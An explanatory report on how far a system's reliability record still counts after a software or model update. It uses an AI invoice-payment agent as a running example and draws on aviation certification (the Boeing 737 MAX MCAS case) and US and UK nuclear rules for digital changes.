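# Carrying Reliability Track Records Across Model Updates and Version Changes

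## What a reliability record shows and why a new version puts it in doubt

A reliability record is a tally of a system's observed successes and failures in known conditions, which people use as evidence of how the system will perform. Aircraft computers, reactor protection systems and railway signals build up such records over years of service. AI agents, which are AI models given tools and instructions so that they can carry out multi-step tasks, also build up records. A good record can bring an agent earned autonomy, meaning that its operator lets it act with less human approval. But a record comes from a particular version of a system, and operators keep changing software after it has earned one.

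Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent checks each invoice against the order and schedules the payment. Staff check its work on 3,000 invoices and find no wrong payments. The company then stops checking payments below a certain sum. A month later, the developer of the underlying model releases a new one, and the company switches the agent to it. The instructions, accounting software and suppliers stay the same, but it is unclear how many of the 3,000 successes still count as evidence that the agent is reliable.

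This section uses several terms, most of them from software reliability engineering. A failure, for this agent, is a payment in the wrong amount or to the wrong account. The operational profile is the mix of tasks a system receives in use and how often each occurs, such as the shares of domestic, foreign-currency and handwritten invoices. The failure probability is the chance that the system fails on one task drawn from that profile; safety engineers call it the "probability of failure on demand". The scaffold, which some writers call the "harness", is the software around the model, including its prompts, tools, memory and context handling. The configuration is everything in force at a given time: model version, scaffold, settings, permissions and serving software. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies this vocabulary to services that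 run on large language models, the text-generating models behind most current agents. Zhao's configuration includes the model's weights, system prompt, retrieval, filters, caching and routing.

A failure probability applies only to a given configuration under a given profile. Suppose the agent mispays one routine invoice in 10,000 and one handwritten invoice in 200. If a tenth of the invoices are handwritten, it fails about once in 1,700 tasks, but the same agent fails about once in 390 if half are. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another, so changing the assumed mix of the two substantially changed its estimated reliability.

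### What 3,000 clean runs establish

Call the failure probability p. If each run is independent of the others, the chance that one run goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n runs in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system with a high p would hardly ever produce a long clean record, so a long clean record is evidence against a high p. To put a number on this, find the p at which a clean record of length n would turn up only 5% of the time:

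(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With n = 3,000, p is about 1 in 1,000. An agent that failed more often than that would get through 3,000 invoices without a mistake less than one time in twenty. This is what it means to have 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulate the same relation: 3,000 clean demands for 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, 4,600 at 99%, and ten times as many for each tenfold reduction in the failure probability.

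The result is an upper limit on the agent's failure probability, not an estimate of it. The true probability could be one in a million or just under 1 in 1,000, and in the second case the company should expect about three wrong payments in its next 3,000. A single failure in the record would have raised the limit to roughly 1 in 630.

### Which assumptions an update breaks

The arithmetic is short because it relies heavily on several assumptions. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the failure probability must stay constant, the mix of inputs in future use must match the mix in the record, each run must be independent of earlier ones, and someone must have noticed every failure.

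Moving the agent to a new model means that p is no longer constant. The new version has its own failure probability, for which n is zero, and at n = 0 the formula gives no upper bound. A modest change in the software need not produce a modest change in p. Engineers can often assume that small changes to a beam or a bearing have small effects, because its strength varies smoothly with its dimensions. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that this reasoning fails for software because a program's response does not vary smoothly with its input, and failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events. There is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and the only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without a failure arising from it. The problem arises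 even before release, when safety-critical software is tested. A test consists of a set number of failure-free runs, and if the program fails, engineers remove the fault. Littlewood and Wright ask how many failure-free runs the repaired program must then complete.

The task mix stays the same after an update only if nobody reacts to the update. A company that thinks the new model is better may well give it invoices that staff used to handle. An agent's own behavior can also change the mix, though less visibly. As Zhao notes, an agent's early actions alter the conditions it meets later in the task. A new model that queries the accounting software in a different order may therefore run into situations that never came up in the 3,000 runs, even when the invoices are the same.

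Small differences of this kind matter more than they seem to, and Ladkin and Littlewood hold that the old and new mixes must be identical, not just similar. Their example is software with a maintenance mode in which it stops performing its critical function. A specific combination of inputs switches this mode on, and that never happened during the ordinary operation that produced the record. If a new user's inputs match the old ones except that they occasionally include this combination, the software will fail, and nobody could have predicted that from the record.

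The independence of the trials is often doubtful even before an update, though the update itself does not reduce it. Suppose the 3,000 invoices came from only 30 suppliers, each with its own template, and that the agent reads a given template either always correctly or always wrongly. The company has then seen only 30 independent trials, and the ceiling is about 1 in 10. Zhao points out more generally that 2,000 responses from a language model can hold far less information than 2,000 independent trials, because they share users, retrieved documents, caches and conversation history. Stored state also undermines independence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) describes a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs, so it works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. An agent that keeps a memory between tasks can have similar faults.

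Staff who have learned to spot the old model's errors may also miss the new model's, particularly if those look more convincing. Zhao cites a comparison across three model families in which the versions adapted to follow instructions were correct more often than their predecessors, but declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers, some of which human checkers overlooked.

Finally, even before the switch, the company may have less of a record than it thinks. If retrieval, caching or routing changed while the agent was processing the 3,000 invoices, the runs come from several configurations, and no single configuration produced all 3,000 successes.

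### Why testing alone runs out

The company could run the new version on 3,000 more invoices, perhaps copies of old ones with the payment step switched off. This is practical for a failure rate ceiling of 1 in 1,000, provided the copies are representative of live work. A ceiling of one in a million would require 3 million clean runs, which would take more than eight years at 1,000 invoices a day.

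Littlewood and Strigini worked out the corresponding limit for systems that run continuously. If an observer with no prior opinion about a program has watched it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it runs a further t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). The program therefore has even odds of running for as long again as it already has. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first watch a billion failure-free hours, which takes about 114,000 years on a single machine. The most often quoted requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

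Other evidence gives limited help. Strong prior belief can stand in for hours of testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief. To arrive at a median of a million hours after a test of a thousand, the observer must more or less start out believing in the million. Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because engineers first remove the faults that show up often. In one command and control system whose test data Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

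A developer's good history also doesn't guarantee that its next product will meet its reliability target. If all n earlier products met their target, and the observer had no prior view, the expected probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes, the ninth product still has a one in ten chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini think this estimate is probably optimistic, since it treats every product as a draw from the same population.

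People want to reuse old records because years of service in many copies of a system can add up to far more running time than any test campaign. A new version appears to make all of that evidence unusable, and the same loss recurs with every release.

### Carrying everything over, or starting from zero

One extreme is to treat the old system's record as the new system's own. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, describes a case from work for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission between 2008 and 2010, in which a company and its partner argued that their software was fit for new American power reactors because it had run for four or five decades with no failures. That follows only if the new reactors place the same demands on the software as its earlier users did. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 accident, in which a small change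 in operational profile from the Ariane 4 rocket had a catastrophic effect on how the software behaved. A new version weakens the inference further, because the old runs could not have revealed a fault that the change introduced.

The opposite extreme is to start from zero. Daniels and Tudor, who work in industry on software safety, say that a reliability claim holds only for the version tested, on the same hardware, and that a new version means repeating the experiment. They allow one exception, for changes made during a test, if someone can justify keeping the earlier data. They also doubt that this kind of statistics suits software. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day.

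IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has a version of the same rule. It lets developers offer past experience as "proven in use" evidence. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, describe its conditions as strict, since the experience must concern an identical system under identical conditions of use, and good behaviour by a slightly different version does not count. The wording seems slightly more flexible about conditions of use. Omron, a maker of industrial control equipment, quotes a clause that requires earlier conditions to be "the same as, or sufficiently close to" the new ones, with analysis and testing to cover any difference. This flexibility does not extend to changes in the system itself.

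Even an unchanged program gets limited credit for its track record. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), the supplement on reused software, allows proven-in-use claims only at the two lowest of the standard's four safety integrity levels. For a function that acts on demand, those levels cover failure probabilities down to 1 in 1,000, which is also the ceiling that the invoice agent reached.

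Restarting the reliability record from zero for a new version prevents anyone from overstating its reliability by relying on the old version's record, but it also discards evidence. Salako and colleagues say the rule could reasonably be called "too Draconian". They accept that after even a small change, one can no longer claim that the old runs are a sample of the process whose future one wants to predict. But the old runs are still relevant, though somewhat less so, and discarding them does the most harm at very low failure rates, where evidence is always scarce. They concede that small changes can radically reduce reliability, but say this is rare.

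That last point may be of limited help for an agent with a new model. It fits a repair to a conventional program, where an engineer can list the changed lines. Replacing a model may change every parameter at once, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two software products are, even for conventional software. The 3,000 successes would surely count for something if the company had only corrected a sentence in the agent's instructions, but it is much harder to say how much they count after a change of model.

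Salako and colleagues start from a no-worse claim, which holds with a stated confidence that the new version's failure probability is no higher than the old version's. For a bug fix, that confidence depends on how often similar fixes have made things worse. They then calculate an upper bound on the new version's failure probability using conservative Bayesian inference, a method that assumes the least favourable prior belief the evidence allows.

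## Software changes on certified airliners and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators, like regulators of nuclear plants and railways, sort changes by kind, and the kind determines how much evidence the manufacturer must produce again. They do not calculate how much of an old version's record still counts. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate, and a manufacturer that later alters the design needs the FAA's approval for the change.

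### How the FAA sorts changes

US rules, as reproduced in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* in August 2026, divide changes into minor and major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that bears on airworthiness, and every other change is major. The FAA can let an applicant approve minor changes by an agreed method before the FAA has seen any data. For a major change, the applicant must submit data, show that "the change and areas affected by the change" comply with the requirements, and certify that it has done so. Because reliability is one of the criteria, an engineer has to judge whether a software change affects reliability before doing the work that would show whether it does.

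eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires a new certificate when a change is so extensive that it calls for a substantially complete investigation of compliance. For smaller changes, the manufacturer amends the existing certificate, and section 21.101, known as the changed product rule, determines which edition of the safety standards applies. The default is the edition in force on the day of application. The manufacturer may use an older one if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, that it does not affect the area in question, or that the newer standard would be impractical or add little to safety. A change is automatically significant if the general configuration or construction principles are not retained, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

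The old approval therefore still applies to everything the change does not affect. Before 2012, the rule's wording required applicants to show that the whole "changed product" complied. In *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012), the FAA narrowed this requirement to the change and the areas it affects, and described the revision as making the text match its original intent. The FAA's guidance on the rule (2016) has an appendix on using service experience to argue for an exception, so a good service record can help a manufacturer stay on an older standard. The FAA has harmonized this guidance with the European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities, and European rules make the same distinction between minor and major changes.

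### What a software change reopens

Manufacturers mostly follow DO-178C, an industry standard that sets objectives for planning, developing and verifying airborne software. The objectives are strictest at level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes how to reuse software that the FAA approved under earlier editions of the standard.

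The developer first reviews the software's usage history in earlier installations. If it finds safety-related service difficulties, mandatory repair orders or open problem reports that could matter in the new installation, it must plan how to resolve them. The developer then checks whether the original development was strict enough for the new use. For example, code that met level 2 of the 1985 edition is acceptable today at levels B, C and D but not at A, however well it has performed. If the software passes both checks and needs no modification, the original approval can serve as the basis for the new installation.

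If the software does need modification, the developer does a change impact analysis to establish how far the modifications extend, what they affect and what the developer must verify again. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) lists what the analysis should cover, including requirements, design, code, the processor, interfaces, configuration data that turns functions on or off, and new versions of development tools. Unedited components also belong in the analysis if the change affects them. For each item, the developer describes the impact and the work needed to keep the software compliant and safe.

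Developers verify the changed code and everything the analysis identifies as affected again, and rely on earlier verification for the rest. They don't have to estimate the new version's failure probability. DO-178C lets a developer claim some credit for product service history as an alternative method, but the credit depends on how closely the earlier operating environment matches the new one and on how the software was modified during that service. For most changes, then, the process depends on how well engineers judge what a change affects.

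### How MCAS grew

Boeing's 737 MAX severely tested that judgment. The FAA certified the original 737 in 1967 and the MAX, its twelfth derivative, in March 2017 on an amended certificate. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) records that a Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

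The MAX's larger engines, mounted in a different position, changed how it handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software in the flight control computer, to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. When a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up and the wing meets the air at a steep angle, MCAS pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface at the tail. It originally read that angle from a single angle-of-attack sensor on the fuselage.

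The fullest account of the 737 MAX's certification is *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team that the FAA assembled from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns, where the aircraft might otherwise have failed the handling requirements. Revision C of the software requirements had only high-speed values in its lookup table, as did an earlier version of MCAS on a military tanker based on the 767. During flight tests, Boeing found that the MAX also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed, so it added low-speed values in Revision D. The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

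The system safety assessment stopped at Revision C, and JATR found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after that point. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, and that adding low speeds therefore required no revision. But the limit on how far a single command could move the stabilizer had also risen, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). The article quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that the new limit let the software move the stabilizer much further than the original safety assessment had specified.

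The KNKT investigators found that Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS command in normal flight as "Major". Only the two higher ratings, Hazardous and Catastrophic, require a manufacturer to analyze the effects of each component failure and the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident. KNKT concluded that such an analysis could have exposed MCAS's reliance on one sensor. Boeing's simulator tests for the rating also never had MCAS move the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees.

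The rating depended on how quickly pilots would react. According to JATR's reconstruction, the reasoning was that a pilot would need one second to recognize the fault and three to respond. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would travel a little over one degree, which a pilot could overcome. JATR found no studies to support the FAA's figures for these times, and a NASA experiment with active airline pilots had found substantially longer ones. At the same rate, MCAS takes about nine seconds to reach 2.5 degrees, and it could then activate again. Boeing judged repeated activations to be no worse than one because it assumed the crew would return the aircraft to balance after each. The Lion Air crew countered the early commands mainly by pulling on the control column and did not consistently trim out the load. The force needed eventually exceeded 100 pounds,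 above the regulatory limit of 75.

Boeing's safety assessment also relied on the aircraft rarely being in certain flight conditions. For an MCAS failure it classed as hazardous, Boeing had to show a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. It multiplied the probability of a system failure by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope, so the system itself had to meet only 1 in 10,000. This argument from the operational profile holds only if 1 in 1,000 is how often the aircraft is actually in those conditions. JATR thought the figure was meant to help engineers choose flight tests and was not a standard basis for this kind of safety claim.

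### What Boeing carried over from earlier aircraft

JATR found that Boeing had based MCAS on data, architecture and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without adequately checking whether they still applied at the level of the whole aircraft. The clearest case is the angle-of-attack sensing system. It was the same as on the previous generation, the 737 NG, and none of the MAX's changes altered it. It therefore counted as neither a change nor an area affected by one, so the certification process did not review it again.

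The NG's record with this sensor could still be a fair guide to how often it would fail, but not to what a failure would do, because a wrong reading could now make the aircraft push its own nose down. On the Lion Air flight, this happened because a replacement sensor was misaligned by about 21 degrees. Change impact analysis traces the effects of what has changed, but here the danger came from an old part affecting a new function. JATR members recommended extending the rule to cover "areas affecting a change".

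Boeing's aircraft-level analysis of sensor failures covered only the worst combination, in which one sensor was lost and the other was wrong. Boeing had already rated that combination as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. On the old aircraft, treating the two failures as independent made the combination extremely improbable, but with MCAS, one wrong sensor could cause a catastrophe.

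Boeing also kept its earlier assumptions about how crews would respond to false angle-of-attack readings, without formally validating them for an aircraft that had MCAS. It justified some exceptions from newer standards by citing the MAX's similarity to the NG and the risk of confusing pilots who flew both, assuming that MAX pilots would be experienced NG pilots. Yet Air Canada bought the MAX as its first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX. Even experienced NG pilots could be misled, because pulling back on the column in earlier 737s normally interrupted an electric nose-down command to the stabilizer, and KNKT found that MCAS disabled this cutout while it was operating.

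Boeing's engineers were also confident in MCAS because a version of it was already operating on the tanker, so they did not regard the function as new. JATR thought the differences in function and implementation were important enough that Boeing should have presented the MAX's version to the FAA's specialists as new.

### Faults in the rule and faults in its use

JATR determined that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, and it judged the process effective for discrete changes. However, it found that the rule did not require an analysis of all interactions across the aircraft, and that the guidance left terms such as "affect" and "substantial" undefined. It also found that the guidance on whether a change is large enough to need a new type certificate concentrated on structure and did not count changes to software or to the crew's role. JATR found that the process handled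 cumulative effects poorly, although the FAA had given the accumulation of small changes as its reason for the rule, according to its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013).

In other cases, Boeing did not do work that existing rules or its own commitments already called for. It had chosen to follow ARP4754A, an industry guideline for aircraft development, and JATR thought the guideline's section on modifications should have governed the reuse of NG analyses. Boeing also relied on pilots as the main protection against MCAS failures before trying to design the hazard out, which went against its own instructions for safe design. KNKT found that Boeing had not submitted required documentation, so the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known of the design change.

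The FAA was partly responsible through its oversight of Boeing. It first kept approval of safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated it to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had that role, and the FAA office supervising them had a staff of 45. JATR believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

The failure to update the safety assessment seems the most serious of these. Even without a new rule, a correct analysis of Revision D would have had to examine what the function could do at low speed with its new authority, and that would soon have led engineers to the sensor. JATR's recommended remedy is still worthwhile, because an engineer who follows the present wording exactly can leave out an unchanged part. JATR members wanted regulators to presume that a change affects the whole aircraft until the manufacturer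 shows otherwise. Taken literally, that would put most of an aircraft's old approval in doubt after every change, but they also recommended that the depth of the assessment be proportional to the impact.

The House committee's majority staff reported that both Boeing and the FAA had suggested the certification complied with FAA regulations, and took this as proof that the regulatory system was flawed. Republicans on the committee called the staff's report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The claim of compliance is credible for the changed product rule, where an independent team agreed, but much weaker for the safety assessment.

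### What changed after the crashes

The FAA (2021) reviewed Boeing's redesign against a list of safety issues that began with the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor and MCAS's repeated commands. The new software compares both sensors and activates MCAS only once for each high angle-of-attack event.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Its main effect on changed aircraft is that manufacturers of large airliners must give the FAA safety-critical information even when the agency has delegated the approval work. The list of required information, as quoted in an FAA text, includes system safety assessments for hazardous or catastrophic failures and any handling quality that meets the regulations only because software augments the flight controls. Boeing originally added MCAS to fix a handling problem of this kind. The Act also directed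 the FAA to work with other authorities to reform the changed product rule.

The FAA has amended section 21.101 only once since the crashes, in February 2024, to add a reference to fuel-efficiency standards. In August 2026 applicants still had to show compliance only for the change and the areas it affects, and the FAA could still exempt unaffected areas from newer standards. However, the FAA finished revising its regulation on system safety assessments in August 2024, as JATR had urged and a working group had recommended in 2001.

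Industry guidance has become more explicit. ARP4754B, which replaced the guideline Boeing had used, requires a documented change impact analysis that classifies each element as new, modified, affected, or unmodified and unaffected, according to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, a vendor's summary. The category determines the assurance work. An engineer using this scheme must at least classify the old sensor, but could still label it unmodified and unaffected by overlooking its influence on a new function.

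### Retraining a machine-learning component

Regulators have so far avoided the hardest version of the problem by limiting what they will approve. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train in advance and then freeze, and excludes models that keep learning in service. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety makes the same distinction between "learned" and "learning" systems. SAE and EUROCAE, which produced much of the guidance described above, formed a joint group to write a dedicated process standard, which SAE numbers ARP6983.

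Retraining a frozen model produces a new version, which the manufacturer has to treat as a design change. Deciding how much to verify again is difficult because retraining, like replacing an agent's model, may change every parameter, so the developer usually cannot show that any part of the network's behavior is unaffected. Under ARP4754B, the sensors and surrounding software might still count as unmodified, but the safest choice is to classify the whole network as modified. The developer would then have to repeat all of the network's performance tests and would use the old version's results mainly as a baseline for comparison.

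## Digital changes at licensed nuclear plants

The operator of a US nuclear plant first judges whether a change needs the regulator's approval. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each plant based partly on a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents and malfunctions it might suffer, and the analyses showing that it would withstand them. Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, which Federal Register (1999) traces to 1962, lets the operator change what the report describes without a license amendment, as long as the change stays below certain thresholds.

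Operators have good reason to stay below the thresholds that require a license amendment. When the Oconee plant in South Carolina sought an amendment for a digital protection and control system, the review lasted from January 2008 to January 2010. It involved 142 document submissions, 16 supplements to the application and four NRC audits, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

NRC (1997) describes section 50.59 as a threshold for prior approval, "rather than a safety or acceptability test", so a change that needs an amendment is not necessarily dangerous.

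### Screening and the eight criteria

The operator first screens the proposed change. Under the definition in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a modification counts as a change only if it affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. In practice, engineers look for possible adverse effects on a design function. If they find none, the change "screens out" and the operator can go ahead without a formal evaluation. Otherwise, the operator evaluates the change and must obtain an amendment if it would do any of the following:

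1. make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of a malfunction in the report more than minimally worse;
5. create the possibility of a type of accident that the report does not cover;
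6. create the possibility of a malfunction, in equipment important to safety, with a different result from any in the report;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel;
8. depart from the methods of analysis that the report relies on.

The operator must record its reasons for deciding that a change needs no license amendment. It sends the NRC a summary at least every two years, so the agency may not learn of a change until well after the operator has made it.

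An engineer can assess a new pump against the second criterion by comparing failure rates. New software has no failure rate to compare, for the same reasons as the invoice agent, so engineers instead judge how well the developer designed and tested it.

The sixth criterion is harder still because it concerns a possibility, and no number of successful runs can show that a failure is impossible. Before 1999, the rule referred to malfunctions "of a different type". The current wording refers to the malfunction's result, so a failure with a new cause does not require an amendment under this criterion if the report already covers its result.

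Suppose a plant has two feedwater pumps, each with its own analog controller, and the operator replaces both controllers with identical digital ones. A software fault could now stop both pumps at once. Losing both pumps is a different result if the safety report considers only the loss of one, but not if the report also considers the loss of all feedwater and shows that the plant can cope.

### When redundant channels share a fault

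Safety systems have redundant channels so that one can fail without disabling the function. If each of two channels fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million demands. This calculation doesn't hold when both channels run the same software, because they can fail on the same input at the same moment, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

Even a small portion of shared failures dominates the chance that both channels fail. If a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other channel, that chance is roughly 0.1 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. This is a hundred times the figure for independent channels.

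The old equipment's record gives little warning of this kind of failure. A long history of analog boards breaking one at a time is good evidence about worn components, but it includes no tests of the new software, which the boards never ran.

### The digital guidance

Industry bodies write much of the guidance on section 50.59, and the NRC endorses it, sometimes with limits. The NRC reports that it endorsed a 1993 guide to digital upgrades in 1995 and the guide's replacement, NEI 01-01, in 2002. NEI is the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

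NEI 01-01 let engineers leave software common-cause failure out of the evaluation if they had reasonable assurance that its likelihood was "sufficiently low". The likelihood had to be much lower than that of the single failures in the safety report, and comparable to that of shared faults the report leaves out, such as maintenance errors. The guidance turned a criterion about possibility into one about likelihood. That seems sensible, since almost any software could conceivably fail, but it makes the evaluation depend on a likelihood that is hard to measure. NRC reported that its inspections had found some operators having difficulty with the guidance.

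In 2018 the NRC issued a supplement on qualitative assessments, in which engineers weigh a system's design features, the quality of its development and its operating experience. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) then published *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020) as Appendix D to NEI 96-07, its general guide to the rule. The NRC endorsed the May 2020 version in *RG 1.187, Rev. 2*.

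During drafting, commenters on the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2018) objected that its discussion of a "different result" under the sixth criterion was not specific to digital equipment and belonged, if anywhere, in the general guidance. Whether a result counts as different depends largely on where engineers look for it. Nearly every software failure is new at the level of a circuit board, but many lead to a plant-level event that the safety report already covers. Under Appendix D, engineers look to the results in the safety analyses, which makes it easier to conclude that a failure is not new.

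In a reply to public comments, NRC said that Appendix D and the 2018 supplement were not directed at replacing reactor protection systems, systems that start emergency safeguards, or the internal logic of either, because these replacements would probably raise additional considerations. The reply also rejected a comparison with an FAA process because that process concerned new approvals, while section 50.59 covers changes to licensed plants. The FAA's changed product rule would be a closer match.

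### The circuit boards at Shearon Harris

A replacement of this excluded kind had already caused a dispute at Shearon Harris, a one-reactor plant in North Carolina. Its solid state protection system combines signals from the plant's instruments and, when enough of them agree, shuts down the reactor or starts emergency equipment. In spring 2012 the operator replaced the system's control boards, which used fixed logic chips, with Westinghouse boards that used programmable chips, which take their logic from a data file.

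The operator initially decided that the change did not need a formal evaluation. NRC's *Shearon Harris Nuclear Power Plant Unit 1* (2013) records that inspectors disagreed, because the software could adversely affect the system's design functions. The operator then did a formal evaluation and again concluded that the change needed no license amendment.

Most of the criteria seem easy to satisfy for these boards. The new boards do the same job as the old ones, so the consequences of an accident stay the same as long as they work, and the replacement does not change any fuel limit or method of analysis. The second criterion is less clear, since the inspectors saw a potential increase in the likelihood of a common-cause failure. But they could not verify the operator's answer to the sixth criterion, because the same software now ran in both of the system's redundant trains and the safety report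 had not covered a software fault that disabled both together.

NEI 01-01, which the operator's procedure cited, called for an analysis of possible software failures and an assessment of how well the developers had built the software. For a system this important, it also called for an analysis of whether the rest of the plant could cope if the software failed everywhere at once. The operator had done none of this because it had not recognized that the boards used software to control their safety functions.

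Westinghouse's analysis of failure modes also omitted software failures. Commercial vendors had developed the boards using design practices and tools that did not meet the quality described in NEI 01-01. Westinghouse warned in its manuals of a new software failure that could occur when maintenance staff used a communication port on one type of board. The inspectors found no evidence that the operator had evaluated this warning.

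Under NRC review guidance, common-cause failure need not be considered further if a device is simple enough to test completely, and the operator argued that Westinghouse's functional tests met this condition. Complete testing would be a strong argument, because if a device has given the right output for every possible combination of inputs and internal states, there is no failure probability left to estimate. The inspectors rejected the operator's argument because the guidance was meant for NRC staff reviewing license applications, and operators could not use it to avoid applying. Their decision left open whether the tests had been complete.

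The NRC found a violation of very low safety significance, and the operator began preparing an amendment request. The boards remained in service because Westinghouse's tests, the plant's periodic tests and the boards' operating experience gave a reasonable expectation that the system would work. The same evidence had not been enough to avoid an amendment, because working boards are weak evidence of whether a rare fault could disable both trains. The plant needed a separate analysis of that risk.

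### What operating history counts for

The eight criteria compare a changed plant with its safety report, so the service record of the old equipment has no formal weight of its own. It can provide a baseline for the second criterion and show what the equipment had to do in service. Both uses came up when a group of reactor owners asked the NRC to review the Westinghouse boards for all its members.

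NRC's *Audit Report* describes a five-day audit in April 2014 that compared the old and new circuits. Staff confirmed that the new boards had a longer calculated time between failures and found that the design removed many points where a single fault could disable a board. This supports the claim that the new hardware is at least as reliable as the old, but calculated failure times normally cover component failures, not errors in the logic.

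The auditors also had trouble tracing requirements from the original drawings to the new ones. Years of good service show that the old boards did what the plant needed, but engineers can use that record to support a new design only if they know exactly what the old boards did. The owners' group agreed to compile a complete matrix of the requirements.

In September 2014, the NRC released its *Final Safety Evaluation For Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group Topical Report WCAP-17867-P*. The owners group had sought the review so that plants could cite the approved report in their own section 50.59 screenings and evaluations. Westinghouse claims in its brochure, *Solid State Protection System Refresh*, that operators can install a package including programmable boards under section 50.59. If that is right, many plants can use evidence from one review of a new design. Sharing evidence this way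 is easier to justify than carrying it from one version to the next, because each plant installs the same boards.

The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, would let operators use calculated changes in the frequency of core damage and of large early radioactive releases to answer the first two criteria. The operator's risk model would have to cover the change fully, and the change would have to preserve safety margins and defense in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection. For software, the model would still need a credible failure probability. The proposal would not change the sixth criterion, so a replacement like the one at Shearon Harris could still need an amendment no matter how small the calculated risk.

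The NRC's chairman expected the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In October 2026 the agency finalized a different rule that deals more directly with predecessor evidence (evidence from an earlier version of a system). Developers can use test data from federal demonstration reactors to support a commercial license, but they must identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

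### Statistical testing in the UK

British practice gives more weight to measuring the new software itself. UK operators also grade modifications by their importance to safety, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation can require its agreement before the most important ones go ahead. For a computer-based safety system, the regulator expects evidence that the developer built the software well, along with independent checks of the finished product, including statistical testing.

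Testers simulate demands on the protection system, such as a loss of coolant pressure, and draw them at random in the proportions they expect in service. Each demand is a sequence of instrument readings over time. Testers reset the system to the same state before each demand, so one trial does not influence the next.

As with the invoice agent, showing at 99% confidence that the new system fails on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands takes about 46,000 demands without a failure. The old system's successes don't count toward that total, but its history can help testers decide which demands to simulate and how often, and one method for replaced protection systems does give the old record some direct weight. A target of about 1 in 10,000 is practical partly because a plant can have a second, different protection system. Sizewell B in Suffolk, for example, has a primary protection system that runs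 on software and a secondary one that doesn't.

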